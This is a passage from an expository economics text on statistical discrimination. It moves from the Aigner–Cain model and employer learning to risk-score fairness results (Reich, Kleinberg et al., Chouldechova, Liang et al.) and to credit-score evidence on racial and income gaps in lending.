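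In the running example, better information narrows the gap between equally able groups. B workers lose 2.5 to a false belief when reliability is 0.5, but only 1 when it is 0.8. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg proved that this holds generally in their model, which, like the basic Aigner–Cain model, has normal distributions and a single task.

With several jobs, more accurate signals can instead widen the gap. In another example from Escudé and colleagues, half of each group are high types, but firms believe that the share is three quarters in group A and one quarter in group B. A safe job yields 1 from a high type and nothing from a low type, while a risky job yields 4 from a high type and loses 4 on a low type. Firms see a good or bad signal for each worker. Their equations give a gap in average pay of 1.50 when signals are right 70 percent of the time and 1.58 when they are right 80 percent of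 the time. In that range, firms avoid losses by putting A workers with bad signals in the safe job, but they still doubt group B too much to put even those with good signals in the risky job. The gap disappears only when signals are perfect.

This bears on rules that require more testing or disclosure, and on the use of algorithms to screen applicants, which people often defend as a way to reduce both error and inequality. More information helps firms place workers, but whether it narrows the gap depends on what firms believed before and which jobs they have to fill. In the example, the gap widens only modestly, and only with fairly specific numbers, so the example shows that more information could widen the gap but doesn't predict that it will.

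### What employers learn over a career

Aigner and Cain's "one consolation" for groups with unequal averages was that employers learn about individual workers over time. If the true averages are 100 for group A and 95 for group B, the gap in pay between equally able workers is 2.5 when employers have only the test score. If each year of work revealed as much about a worker as the test did, the gap would be 1.7 after one year and 0.8 after four. If employers are wrong about group B and its true average is also 100, learning about individuals also raises the group's average pay, from 97.5 towards 100.

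To test whether employers learn, a researcher needs information about workers that employers lacked when hiring them. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, used a US government survey that had followed people who were 14 to 21 in 1978. The survey included their fathers' education, their siblings' wages, and their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures skills like reading and arithmetic. Employers generally could not see these scores. Altonji and Pierret analyzed the wages of white and Black men up to 1992.

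If employers first judge young workers by their schooling and then learn from their work, then as workers gain experience, their wages should depend less on schooling and more on test scores that employers don't see. Wages changed in both of these ways. This suggests that, in the case of education, employers begin with the average for people with the same schooling and gradually replace it with what they observe of each worker.

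Beliefs about race are harder to test, partly because US law forbids employers to use race. The example with averages of 100 and 95 shows what to look for. If employers use group membership, the gap in average pay is 5 from the first day onwards. If they obey the law and use only the score, the gap starts at 2.6 and grows towards 5 as they learn what each worker can do, even though each worker's pay becomes more accurate.

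Altonji and Pierret found little evidence that employers used race as a signal in setting wages. This is reassuring about one form of unequal treatment, but it also means that less inequality can disappear as employers learn about individual workers. Such learning can remove the inequality that comes from judging people by their group, but not the differences in average productivity that unequal schooling has already caused.

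They asked readers to treat the result on race with caution. Employers' early impressions may decide who gets training, and prejudice may matter more in senior jobs, so a gap that changes over a career has several possible causes. They assumed that employers' beliefs about groups are accurate. They also assumed that every employer can see a worker's whole record, whereas Lepage assumed the opposite. They studied wages but not hiring, where a false belief does most to prevent its own correction.

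Later studies find that employers learn about workers' ability, but their results differ on how completely. Fabian Lange, in *The Speed of Employer Learning* (2007), estimated that employers' initial errors halve within about three years, which would cut the gap of 2.5 to about 1.25. In *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital* (2010), Peter Arcidiacono, Patrick Bayer and Aurel Hizmo found that employers know college graduates' ability almost perfectly from the start but learn about high-school graduates only gradually, so workers without a degree wait longer to be judged accurately.

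In *Employer Learning, Productivity, and the Earnings Distribution* (2014), Lisa Kahn and Lange used twenty years of pay and performance records from one large firm. They found that workers' productivity keeps changing, so the firm's information is always partly out of date and pay differs from productivity throughout a career. On this evidence, γ rises after hiring but does not reach 1, so employers always give some weight to the group average.

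## Risk scores as signals

Lenders usually judge applicants by a risk score rather than a test. A statistical model computes the score from data on income, debts and past payments to predict how well the applicant will be able to repay. As with credit scores, a higher score here means a better applicant. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, rebuilt the Aigner–Cain model around such scores to explain why a lender that never sees an applicant's group can still turn away a larger share of the good borrowers in one group than in another.

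### A prediction in place of a test score

Aigner and Cain's signal is ability plus noise, y = q + u. Reich's signal is already a prediction, so the equation becomes

q = s + e

where q is the applicant's capacity to repay, s is the risk score, and e is whatever the data do not reveal.

The error in this equation behaves differently from the error in the first, though the equation looks like a rearrangement of it. The error in a test score is unrelated to ability, so test scores vary more than ability does. The error in a good prediction is unrelated to the prediction. If applicants with high risk scores tended to fall short of their scores, the lender could predict better by lowering high scores. Risk scores therefore vary less than ability. Reich assumes normal distributions, as Aigner and Cain did, so s and e are independent.

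What score can an applicant of a given ability expect? The best line for predicting s from q has the slope Cov(s, q)/Var(q). Since s and e are independent, Cov(s, q) is just Var(s), and the slope is

γ = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

This is the share of the variance in ability that the score captures. Scores are right on average, so the line passes through the group mean α for both quantities:

E(s|q) = (1 − γ)α + γq

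This is Equation 6 of the 1977 paper, because Aigner and Cain's predicted ability, q̂, is a risk score in Reich's sense. The equation splits ability into a prediction and an error that is independent of the prediction. In the running example, the predictions have a variance of 80 in group A and 50 in group B, and the errors have variances of 20 and 50. The predictions therefore account for 0.8 of the variance in ability in group A and 0.5 in group B, which are the reliabilities of the two tests.

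### Why hiding group membership changes nothing

Reich's model changes how the group mean gets into the score. Aigner and Cain's employer has to know a worker's group to give weight to its mean. Reich's lender never sees the group, but the data explain the whole difference between the groups, so A and B applicants with the same data have the same average ability.

The score s is therefore the best estimate of an applicant's ability whether or not the lender sees the group. Among B applicants with a score of 105, for example, some may have high incomes and large debts, and others modest incomes and no debts. Each of these combinations has an average ability of 105 among all applicants and, by assumption, among B applicants too. The average across all B applicants with that score is therefore also 105. The same holds for group A.

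A small example shows how group means still affect the scores of equally able applicants. Suppose the lender sees only whether income is low or high, and that average ability is 90 for people with low incomes and 110 for people with high incomes, in both groups. Ability varies randomly around these averages, with a standard deviation of 10. Half of group A has a high income but only a quarter of group B does, so average ability is 100 in A and 95 in B. Among applicants whose true ability is 110, 88 percent in group A have a high income and so a score of 110, compared with 71 percent in group B. The others get a score of 90. The lender treats everyone with the same income alike, but an able B applicant is more likely than an equally able A applicant to look like a poor risk, because a larger share of able B applicants have low incomes.

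This differs from the earlier case, in which the law hid group membership and employers had only a test score. A B worker who scored 110 gained 1.4 from that ban because the score left part of the group difference unexplained. The effect of hiding group membership depends on how much of the difference the other data explain. Reich's assumption is the extreme case in which they explain all of it, and real data will usually fall between the two cases.

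### How many qualified applicants get a loan

Reich calls an applicant creditworthy, or qualified, if their ability is above 0. In her main illustration, average ability is 0 in one group (A here) and −1 in the other (B). The score and the error each have a variance of 1 in both groups, so γ is 0.5. Half of group A and 24 percent of group B are qualified. The lender accepts everyone whose score is above a single cutoff used for both groups.

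The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who are accepted. In group A, with a cutoff of +1, 14.6 percent of applicants are both accepted (s above 1) and qualified (s + e above 0), and 50 percent are qualified overall, so the rate is 29 percent. In group B, the same calculation gives 2.06 percent divided by 24 percent, or about 9 percent.

| True positive rate | Cutoff −1 | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff +1 |
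|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 97% | 75% | 29% |
| Group B, same quality of data | 88% | 45% | 9% |
| Group B, better data | 98% | 71% | 23% |

At the cutoff of +1, about 92 percent of accepted applicants from group A are qualified, compared with 90 percent from group B. A lender who checked only loan outcomes would see almost no difference between the groups, although a qualified A applicant is more than three times as likely to get a loan as a qualified B applicant. This gap is much smaller at a lenient cutoff, where most qualified applicants are accepted.

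The last row shows Reich's remedy, better data on group B. This raises the variance of B's scores to 1.6 and cuts the error variance to 0.4, so γ rises to 0.8. Ability does not change, but B's scores now follow it more closely and bunch less around −1. The true positive rate at the strict cutoff rises from 9 to 23 percent. To reach group A's 29 percent, the data on group B would have to capture about 92 percent of the variance in ability, compared with 50 percent for group A.

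The table probably understates the value of better data, because the lender in the model looks only at predicted ability. At a score of 1, an A applicant has an 84 percent chance of being qualified, while a B applicant with the better data has a 94 percent chance, because the prediction is more certain. A lender who required an 84 percent chance from every applicant would accept B applicants down to a score of about 0.63 and would reach 39 percent of the qualified ones, a larger share than in group A. The same distinction between equal predictions and equal chances of success arises in hiring under Guion's rule.

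### What equal chances require

Reich also proved two results that need no normal distributions. They rest on an identity:

true positive rate = (share of accepted who are qualified) × (share accepted) ÷ (share qualified)

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 25 in B. Group B then makes up a third of the qualified applicants. Reich calls a group over-represented if its share of the accepted applicants is larger than its share of the qualified ones. The dividing line is Thorndike's 1971 proportional rule, which makes the two shares equal.

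Proposition 1 concerns a lender who makes some mistakes in both groups. If qualified B applicants are at least as likely to get a loan as qualified A applicants, and the same is true of unqualified applicants, then group B must be over-represented. If it were not, the lender would accept at least twice as many A applicants as B applicants. Since qualified B applicants are at least as likely to be accepted as qualified A applicants, the accepted B applicants would have to be qualified at least as often as the accepted A applicants. But group B has 75 unqualified applicants and group A has only 50, so the lender would accept at least one and a half times as many unqualified applicants from B, out of at most half as many acceptances. The accepted B applicants would then be qualified less often, which is a contradiction.

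In lending, few people would insist that unqualified applicants have equal chances of a loan. Theorem 1 drops that requirement. For qualified B applicants to do at least as well as qualified A applicants, one of two things must be true:

- Group B is over-represented among the accepted applicants.
- The lender's decisions are more accurate for group B, meaning that accepted B applicants are qualified at least as often as accepted A applicants, and rejected B applicants are unqualified more often than rejected A applicants.

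The proof uses the identity again. Suppose qualified members of group B do no worse than those of group A. If group B is not over-represented, its accepted applicants must then be qualified at least as often as group A's. The lender also rejects more people from group B, which has fewer qualified people to reject by mistake, so mistakes must be a smaller share of its rejections than of group A's.

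The condition on rejected applicants is easy to meet because a smaller share of B applicants is qualified to begin with. At the cutoff of +1, with data of the same quality, 78 percent of rejected B applicants are unqualified, compared with 58 percent of rejected A applicants. The condition on accepted applicants is harder, and group B does not meet it, since 90 percent of its accepted applicants are qualified, compared with 92 percent of group A's. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. With the better data, 98 percent of accepted B applicants are qualified and both conditions hold, but group B's true positive rate is still 23 percent, compared with 29 percent for group A.

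### Lower cutoffs or better data

Theorem 1 suggests two policies. A lender can lower the cutoff for the group with the lower average, which Reich treats as traditional affirmative action, or it can collect better data on that group, which she calls "affirmative information". She compared them in a simulation using the US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation. She used people's answers from two years earlier to predict whether they would report in 2016 that they could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. She divided the sample into people who had studied beyond high school (55 percent) and people who had not. About 93 percent of the first group and 89 percent of the second had paid.

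Her basic score used only total assets, total debt and monthly income. At every cutoff, it approved a smaller share of the less-educated people who went on to pay, and of those who did not.

For affirmative action, Reich lowered the cutoff for less-educated applicants until the true positive rates matched, which reduced the share of loans repaid. For affirmative information, she left the cutoffs unchanged and built new scores for the less-educated group from a much larger set of answers, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes. Compared with affirmative action, this led to a larger share of loans being repaid at every cutoff, while the less-educated group's true positive rate rose at many cutoffs, but by less.

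She then let the lender respond. The lender's profit is the number of good loans minus k for each default, so with k = 10 it approves anyone with more than a 91 percent chance of paying. Under affirmative action, the lender raised its cutoff for the more-educated group, and the two groups' true positive rates became equal at a value between their earlier levels. The lender stopped lending once k reached about 45. With better data, the more-educated group's true positive rate hardly changed, and the less-educated group's rose above its level under affirmative action for all but the lowest values of k.

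Reich cautions that data cost money to collect and that the simulation does not charge the lender for them. Better data may also do little where the lender is lenient. When the cutoff is below a group's average, more information lowers the share of the group that passes, as it does with employers who read applications closely. Some of the people rejected as a result are qualified.

The simulation's results may also not carry over to real lending, because nobody applied for a loan and paying the rent is not the same as repaying a lender. The better data cut the average squared error for the less-educated group from 0.098 to 0.092. Giving everyone in that group the same 89 percent chance would produce an error of about 0.098, so the basic score must have had very little predictive value for them, and even the detailed answers removed only about 6 percent of the error. A lender with a good credit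 history for every applicant might gain less from extra data. Building a separate score for one group is also a group-aware policy. Education is not a protected trait in US lending law, but race and sex are, so a lender who wanted to improve scores for a racial group or for one sex would probably have to collect the extra data from everyone.

### Calibration against equal error rates

Reich's lender makes accurate predictions and still accepts the qualified members of the two groups at different rates. Two papers had shown that this conflict does not come from her model. Both responded to a dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial tool for rating how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that defendants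 rated high-risk reoffended at the same rate regardless of race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions for a score that states a probability:

- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70 percent have the outcome.
- The average score of people who have the outcome is the same in both groups.
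- The average score of people who do not have it is the same in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the outcome is equally common in both. The proof takes two equations. Return to the 100 applicants in each group, with 50 qualified in A and 25 in B. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of qualified people, so the total is 50 in group A and 25 in group B. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y that of qualified ones, the same in both groups. Then

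Group A: 50x + 50y = 50, so x + y = 1

Group B: 75x + 25y = 25, so 3x + y = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unqualified applicant has a score of 0 and every qualified applicant a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

The imbalance can be large. In Reich's example, the scores, converted into chances of being qualified, average 67 percent for qualified A applicants and 47 percent for qualified B applicants. For unqualified applicants, the averages are 33 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B. The scores are calibrated but violate both of the other conditions.

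The theorem covers human judgement as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Like Reich, they assume that group membership adds no information once the data are known, but in their case the assumption restricts the result little, because the data can include group membership.

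Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a lender's scores may still not meet them. If groups A and B have the same average ability but test reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the most accurate scores rate able A applicants higher than equally able B applicants. To meet all three conditions, the lender would have to discard information, for example by giving everyone the same score or by adding noise to A's test until it was as unreliable as B's.

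Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender accepts 60 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, and 75 percent of the people it accepts are qualified in each group. In group A, it accepts 30 qualified people, so it must accept 40 people in all, including 10 of the 50 who are unqualified. In group B, it accepts 15 qualified people and 20 in all, including 5 of the 75 who are unqualified. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people accepted, is 20 percent in group A and 7 percent in group B. In general,

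false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

where p is the share of the group that is qualified and v is the share of accepted people who are qualified. If p differs between the groups and v does not, the two error rates cannot both be equal.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. A high-risk rating is bad for the defendant, so the higher false positive rate harms the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping high-risk ratings equally accurate for both groups, would make the tool miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the accuracy of the ratings differ, for instance by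 using a different cutoff for each group.

She also warned that the data might mislead because they record who was caught rather than who reoffended. In the figures she cites, US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are wrong, and equal accuracy on these data would not mean that the scores predict actual reoffending equally well for each group. Lenders have a similar problem because they see repayment only for the people they accepted.

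### Unequal averages or unequal tests

The Aigner–Cain model allows groups to differ in average ability or in the reliability of their tests. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, argue that these two differences have different consequences for fairness. In their model, applicants are either qualified or unqualified. Only qualified applicants can clearly pass the test and only unqualified applicants can clearly fail it, but either can get an inconclusive result. The employer hires everyone who clearly passes, rejects everyone who clearly fails, and decides how many of the rest to hire.

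Suppose first that the test gives a clear result half the time for both groups, but 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B are qualified. If the employer hires everyone who clearly passes or has an inconclusive result, it hires all the qualified people and half the unqualified people in each group. The error rates are then equal across groups without the employer using group membership. But 67 percent of the A workers hired are qualified, compared with 40 percent of the B workers hired.

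Suppose the groups are equally qualified, but the test gives a clear result 80 percent of the time for group A and 50 percent for group B. Hiring more people with inconclusive results raises the share of qualified people hired and lowers the share of unqualified people rejected by the same amount. The two shares therefore always add up to 1.8 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so no policy on inconclusive results can make both shares equal across the groups. Patty and Penn conclude that arguments for group-blind rules may be "fundamentally misguided" when the data are noisier for one group.

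Patty and Penn's first case and Reich's example both have groups that differ only in their averages, but they reach different results because they use different signals. Patty and Penn's test, like Aigner and Cain's raw test score, depends only on whether a person is qualified, so qualified people in both groups get the same range of results. Reich's risk score depends on things like income, which differ between the groups even among equally able people, so a single cutoff gives the groups unequal error rates. A group-blind cutoff therefore equalises errors for a good enough test, but generally not for a good prediction.

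They also contrast the questions that researchers in the two fields ask. Researchers on algorithmic fairness usually take people's qualifications as given and ask how to sort them fairly. Those who study statistical discrimination ask why a rational employer would treat groups differently, and often let people decide whether to become qualified, as Lundberg and Startz did with training. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023), also by Patty and Penn, connects the rival standards to what individuals want. Before a decision, people care about their chances given how they have behaved. If error rates are equal across groups, nobody has a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. After the decision, people care about what others will infer from it. If accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and the same holds for rejected people, others will infer the same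 thing about a member of either group, so again nobody has a reason to wish to switch. This reasoning assumes that people in both groups want the same things.

The conflict between the standards is therefore partly between fairness to people still deciding what to do and fairness to people whose results are known. Equal error rates matter more if the aim is to give both groups the same reason to train or save. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that focusing on market design and incentives, as economists do, leads to better outcomes than regulating the algorithms directly.

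### Trading accuracy for equality

If no score can satisfy every standard, a regulator has to decide how much accuracy to give up for greater equality. In *Algorithm Design* (2021; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2026), Liang, Lu and colleagues worked out when the two goals conflict. They measure a decision rule's accuracy for a group by the average size of its errors, and call a rule fairer if the gap between the groups' errors is smaller. Their "fairness-accuracy frontier" contains every outcome where it is impossible to reduce both groups' errors without widening the gap.

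The shape of the frontier depends on the data. The data are "group-balanced" if each group has smaller errors than the other under the rule that is best for it. They are "group-skewed" towards a group if that group has smaller errors under both its own best rule and the other group's.

This distinction separates the two versions of the Aigner–Cain model. Here, the error is the average squared difference between pay and ability, and the employer sees only the test score.

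| | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal averages (100 and 95), reliability 0.5: pay everyone on A's line | 50 | 56.25 |
| Unequal averages, reliability 0.5: pay everyone on B's line | 56.25 | 50 |
| Equal averages, reliability 0.8 and 0.5: pay everyone on A's line | 20 | 68 |
| Equal averages, reliability 0.8 and 0.5: pay everyone on B's line | 31.25 | 50 |

When the groups' averages differ, the data are balanced, so no preference for equality, however strong, can justify a policy that makes predictions worse for both groups. Liang and colleagues also prove that, in this case, banning the use of group membership is a mistake for everyone who prefers smaller errors and a smaller gap between the groups' errors. In the example, separate pay lines give both groups an error of 50, while the best single line gives both an error of about 51.5.

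This result depends on judging a rule by the size of its errors. The single line also raises B workers' average pay by 1.2 and lowers A workers' by 1.2. Someone who wants to raise B workers' pay therefore has a reason to support the ban. The theorem leaves this reason out because it treats overpaying a worker as just as bad as underpaying one.

When the data are less reliable for group B, they are skewed towards group A. If employers may use group membership, the errors are 20 for A and 50 for B. The employer cannot reduce B's error with the data it has, so it can close the gap only by predicting A workers' ability less accurately, until A's error is also 50. No B worker gains from this. Some people might still prefer equal errors. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 percent of participants chose a more equal division of money that left people worse off. For everyone else,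 this is an argument for getting better data on group B, as Reich proposed.

The choice of error measure also matters in Reich's own example. With a cutoff of 0, the lender makes the wrong decision about 25 percent of A applicants and 18 percent of B applicants, so by this measure the score works better for group B. But the lender accepts 75 percent of qualified A applicants and only 45 percent of qualified B applicants. The overall error rate for group B is low because most B applicants are unqualified and easy to reject correctly.

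Regulators can often control which data a lender or college uses, but not the rule it applies to them. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a test identifies qualified people perfectly in one group and is right 60 percent of the time in the other. Half of each group is qualified. If a college uses the test, it makes no errors in the first group and misjudges 40 percent of the second. If the regulator bans the test, the college misjudges half of each group. A regulator who cares only about equality between the groups would choose the ban.

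If the college were allowed to know applicants' groups, the regulator could do better by blurring the first group's results until they were also right only 60 percent of the time. Both groups would then have an error of 40 percent instead of 50. Liang and colleagues prove that if decision-makers may use group membership, a complete ban on any other useful information is never the best policy. Where the law forbids using race, as US law now does in college admissions, a complete ban on test scores can be the best choice for some regulators.

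All this assumes that the regulator knows how the data relate to outcomes in each group. Liang and colleagues tried their method on two widely used health datasets. One was group-skewed, and the other was a borderline case of balance in which the best rule for each group gave both groups equal errors. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) shows how to estimate the frontier from a sample and test whether the gap between a given algorithm and the frontier is larger than chance would produce.

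## Evidence from lending

Credit scores allow a more direct test of the Aigner–Cain model than most job data do, because credit bureaus record whether people later repaid their debts. Researchers can therefore check for both group differences the model allows: in the reliability of the signal and in the average level of the quality it is meant to reveal.

### How well scores predict repayment

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million US consumers to property deeds, details of mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They asked how well VantageScore, a widely used credit score, predicts repayment by people who apply for a mortgage. Credit files do not list race, so Blattner and Nelson estimated it from names and addresses, and grouped all racial and ethnic minorities together. They counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated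 incomes as low-income. The study was still a working paper in 2024, according to the citation in *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit*, an article on anonymous loan applications.

A mortgage lender never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore tracked rejected applicants' other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, which about nine in ten of them had. They counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on such a debt within two years. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, because among people who did get a mortgage, only 42 percent of those who fell that far behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage.

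They measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means the score ranks every repayer above every defaulter. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, 7 percent lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9 percent lower.

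Noisier scores for one group would produce these gaps. Equally noisy scores would too if that group's applicants were more alike, because a narrower range of ability also lowers reliability.

### The formula or the file

A credit score might fit minority borrowers badly because the law bars the companies that build it from using race, and because minority borrowers make up a small part of the data they build it from. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own scores from 219 items in the credit files of about 365,000 applicants.

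| Score | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One machine-learning formula for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate formula for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One formula, with both groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Using a separate formula for each group is the lending counterpart of the separate pay lines in the Aigner–Cain model. Here it barely helped, because the same items in a credit file predict default in both groups, with similar weights. Blattner and Nelson concluded that the problem is in the credit files themselves.

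A "thin" credit file contains few accounts or a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner told Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, that one old late payment can also do outsized damage to a thin file.

Thin files explain only part of the AUC gap. About 15 percent of non-minority applicants and 14 percent of minority applicants had a thin file with no late payments. But 32 percent of non-minority applicants and 53 percent of minority applicants had been at least 90 days late on a debt, and scores predict poorly for these people too. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files explained 46 percent of the AUC gap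 for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

The rest of the gap appears among people with similar files, mostly those who have never missed a payment. In thin files with a clean record, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. In thin files with a serious past default, the figures were 0.688 and 0.665. Scores are therefore less accurate for minority borrowers mainly when predicting a first default.

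Blattner and Nelson considered two explanations for the accuracy gap. Minority borrowers may more often use lenders, such as payday lenders, that do not report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. But the gap did not narrow when Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their models. Minority and low-income borrowers may also have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any credit file. If so, part of the noise comes from future events, and credit bureaus could not remove it by collecting more data about the past.

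### Finding the borrowers on the margin

Blattner and Nelson use a close relative of the 1977 model to distinguish noisy scores from a narrow range of ability. Each applicant has an ability to repay that the lender cannot see, and a credit score equal to that ability plus normally distributed random error. A second signal represents everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan relative to the house price. The lender predicts ability by taking a weighted average of the two signals and the group mean, with more weight on the more precise signals, and approves applicants whose predicted ability is above a cutoff.

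Blattner and Nelson inferred how much lenders know about applicants by comparing the default rate of the average approved borrower with that of the marginal borrower, who only just got a loan. If a lender's information were useless, it would in effect approve people at random, and marginal borrowers would default no more often than average ones. The more a lender knows, the riskier its marginal borrowers are compared with the rest.

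Lenders do not record which borrowers were marginal, but bank examinations help to identify them. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators check whether banks meet the credit needs of poorer areas. They examine large banks every two years and small ones every five, and a bad result can block a merger. Banks lend more in these areas in the year before an examination, and the extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly turned down. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the marginal default rate is 30 percent. The examination timetable does not depend on how local borrowers are doing, and Blattner and Nelson compared banks facing an examination with other banks lending in the same area at the same time.

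| | Default rate, average borrower | Default rate, marginal borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Minority | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Higher income | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Low income | 6.7% | 13.8% |

These figures also test Becker's theory. A lender with a distaste for minority borrowers would accept them only if they were safer than others at the margin, and they were not. The test is weak, however, because the standard errors on the two marginal rates, 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, are too large to rule out moderate prejudice. The low-income estimate is even less precise, with a standard error of 7.9 points. All four marginal rates come from homeowners refinancing a mortgage.

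### What equal precision would change

The next table shows Blattner and Nelson's estimates and, in the third row, the reliabilities they imply.

| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of ability | 28.7 | 16.0 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| Variance of the score's error | 0.50 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Reliability of the score | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Share approved | 54.5% | 37.4% | 53.5% | 35.7% |
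| Share approved if errors were equally small | 54.5% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 36.5% |

The standard deviation of the error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. On these estimates, the premise that Aigner and Cain had to argue for in 1977 is true of credit scores. The difference in reliability is much smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 in the running example. Reliability is high in every group because ability here means a person's underlying risk, rather than whether that person defaults. Even a lender who knew that risk exactly could not tell which borrowers would default.

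Low-income applicants' scores, by contrast, contain only slightly more error than other people's. The AUC for this group is low mostly because its members are similar to one another in risk.

If minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, the gap in approval rates would fall from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Equal precision for low-income applicants would narrow their gap with higher-income applicants only from 17.8 to 17.0 points. According to the paper's abstract, approval gaps for disadvantaged groups would shrink by about half, but the detailed results support this only for minority applicants.

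The improvement also depends on how lenders react. Under the hiring model's cutoff formula, increasing reliability from 0.87 to 0.97 spreads out the predictions and raises the share of minority applicants above a fixed cutoff only from 37.4 to about 38 percent. Most of the rise to 45.4 percent must therefore come from lower cutoffs. Blattner and Nelson assume that competition keeps lenders at zero profit, so when better scores prevent some bad loans, lenders can accept applicants with lower predictions and still break even. A lender with little competition might keep the gain as profit instead.

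With better scores, nearly half of the additional approvals would go to people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted.

### Same score, different repayment

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census forms and tax returns for more than 25 million people. The linked data included each person's self-reported race and, for many people, their parents' income. Most of the results concern people born between 1978 and 1985, who were 35 to 42 years old in 2020. In this group the average VantageScore was 701 for White people and 601 for Black people.

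Among people with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people, 47 percent of White people, and 39 percent of Asian people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the next four years. Rates at this score also differed by family background, at 54 percent for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth and 43 percent for those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

Contrary to Reich's assumption, the credit file does not fully explain the difference in repayment between the groups. The lending data look more like the earlier example with unequal averages, in which the same test score predicts less ability for a B worker than for an A worker. Scoring companies cannot adjust for this because they are not allowed to use race. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if they did, the 100-point gap in average scores would grow to about 130. Credit files therefore already account for about three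 quarters of the gap that would appear if scores used race.

The 14-point difference in repayment could arise even if nothing is wrong with the formula. Blattner and Nelson saw a similar pattern in their own data and showed by simulation that random error alone can produce it when groups differ in average risk. Bakker and colleagues found much the same gaps when they replaced VantageScore with their own prediction from the credit files.

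The gap at a given score is largest for people in their early twenties, who have short credit histories. It shrinks as they build a record and stays roughly constant from about age 30. Over the same years the gap in average scores widens. The pay gap grows in the same way when group-blind employers learn about workers on the job.

### Same repayment, different score

Among people who had no serious late payment in the next four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower than White people's. The table compares this gap with the gaps among everyone and among people who never paid late between 1997 and 2020.

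| People compared | White score minus Black score | Richest fifth of parents minus poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score | 100 | 110 |
| No serious late payment in the four years after the score | 71 | 76 |
| No late payment at all from 1997 to 2020 | 13 | 12 |

This is the pull towards group averages in Equation 6, which gives equally able people lower scores on average if their group's average is lower. A score that ignores group membership still produces this pull, because the contents of credit files differ between groups. For example, some parents add a child to their credit card as an authorised user, which tends to raise the child's score. Black and Hispanic children are half as likely as White children to have such an account, so a careful Black borrower may start with a shorter file than an equally careful White one.

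However, 71 points overstates the pull, because people who repaid for four years can still differ in their ability to repay. Suppose a score gave each person's exact chance of repaying. In group A, three quarters of people have a 90 percent chance and the rest have a 50 percent chance, and in group B the proportions are reversed. Among those who go on to repay, the average score would be 84 in group A and 65 in group B. Many of those who repaid in group B would have been risky borrowers whose low scores were accurate.

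A spotless record over 24 years is much better evidence of ability, and among borrowers who have one, the gap falls to 13 points. But this comparison leaves out people who once paid late and have been reliable since, who are among those a score is most likely to underrate. The gap between equally able borrowers is probably somewhere between the two figures.

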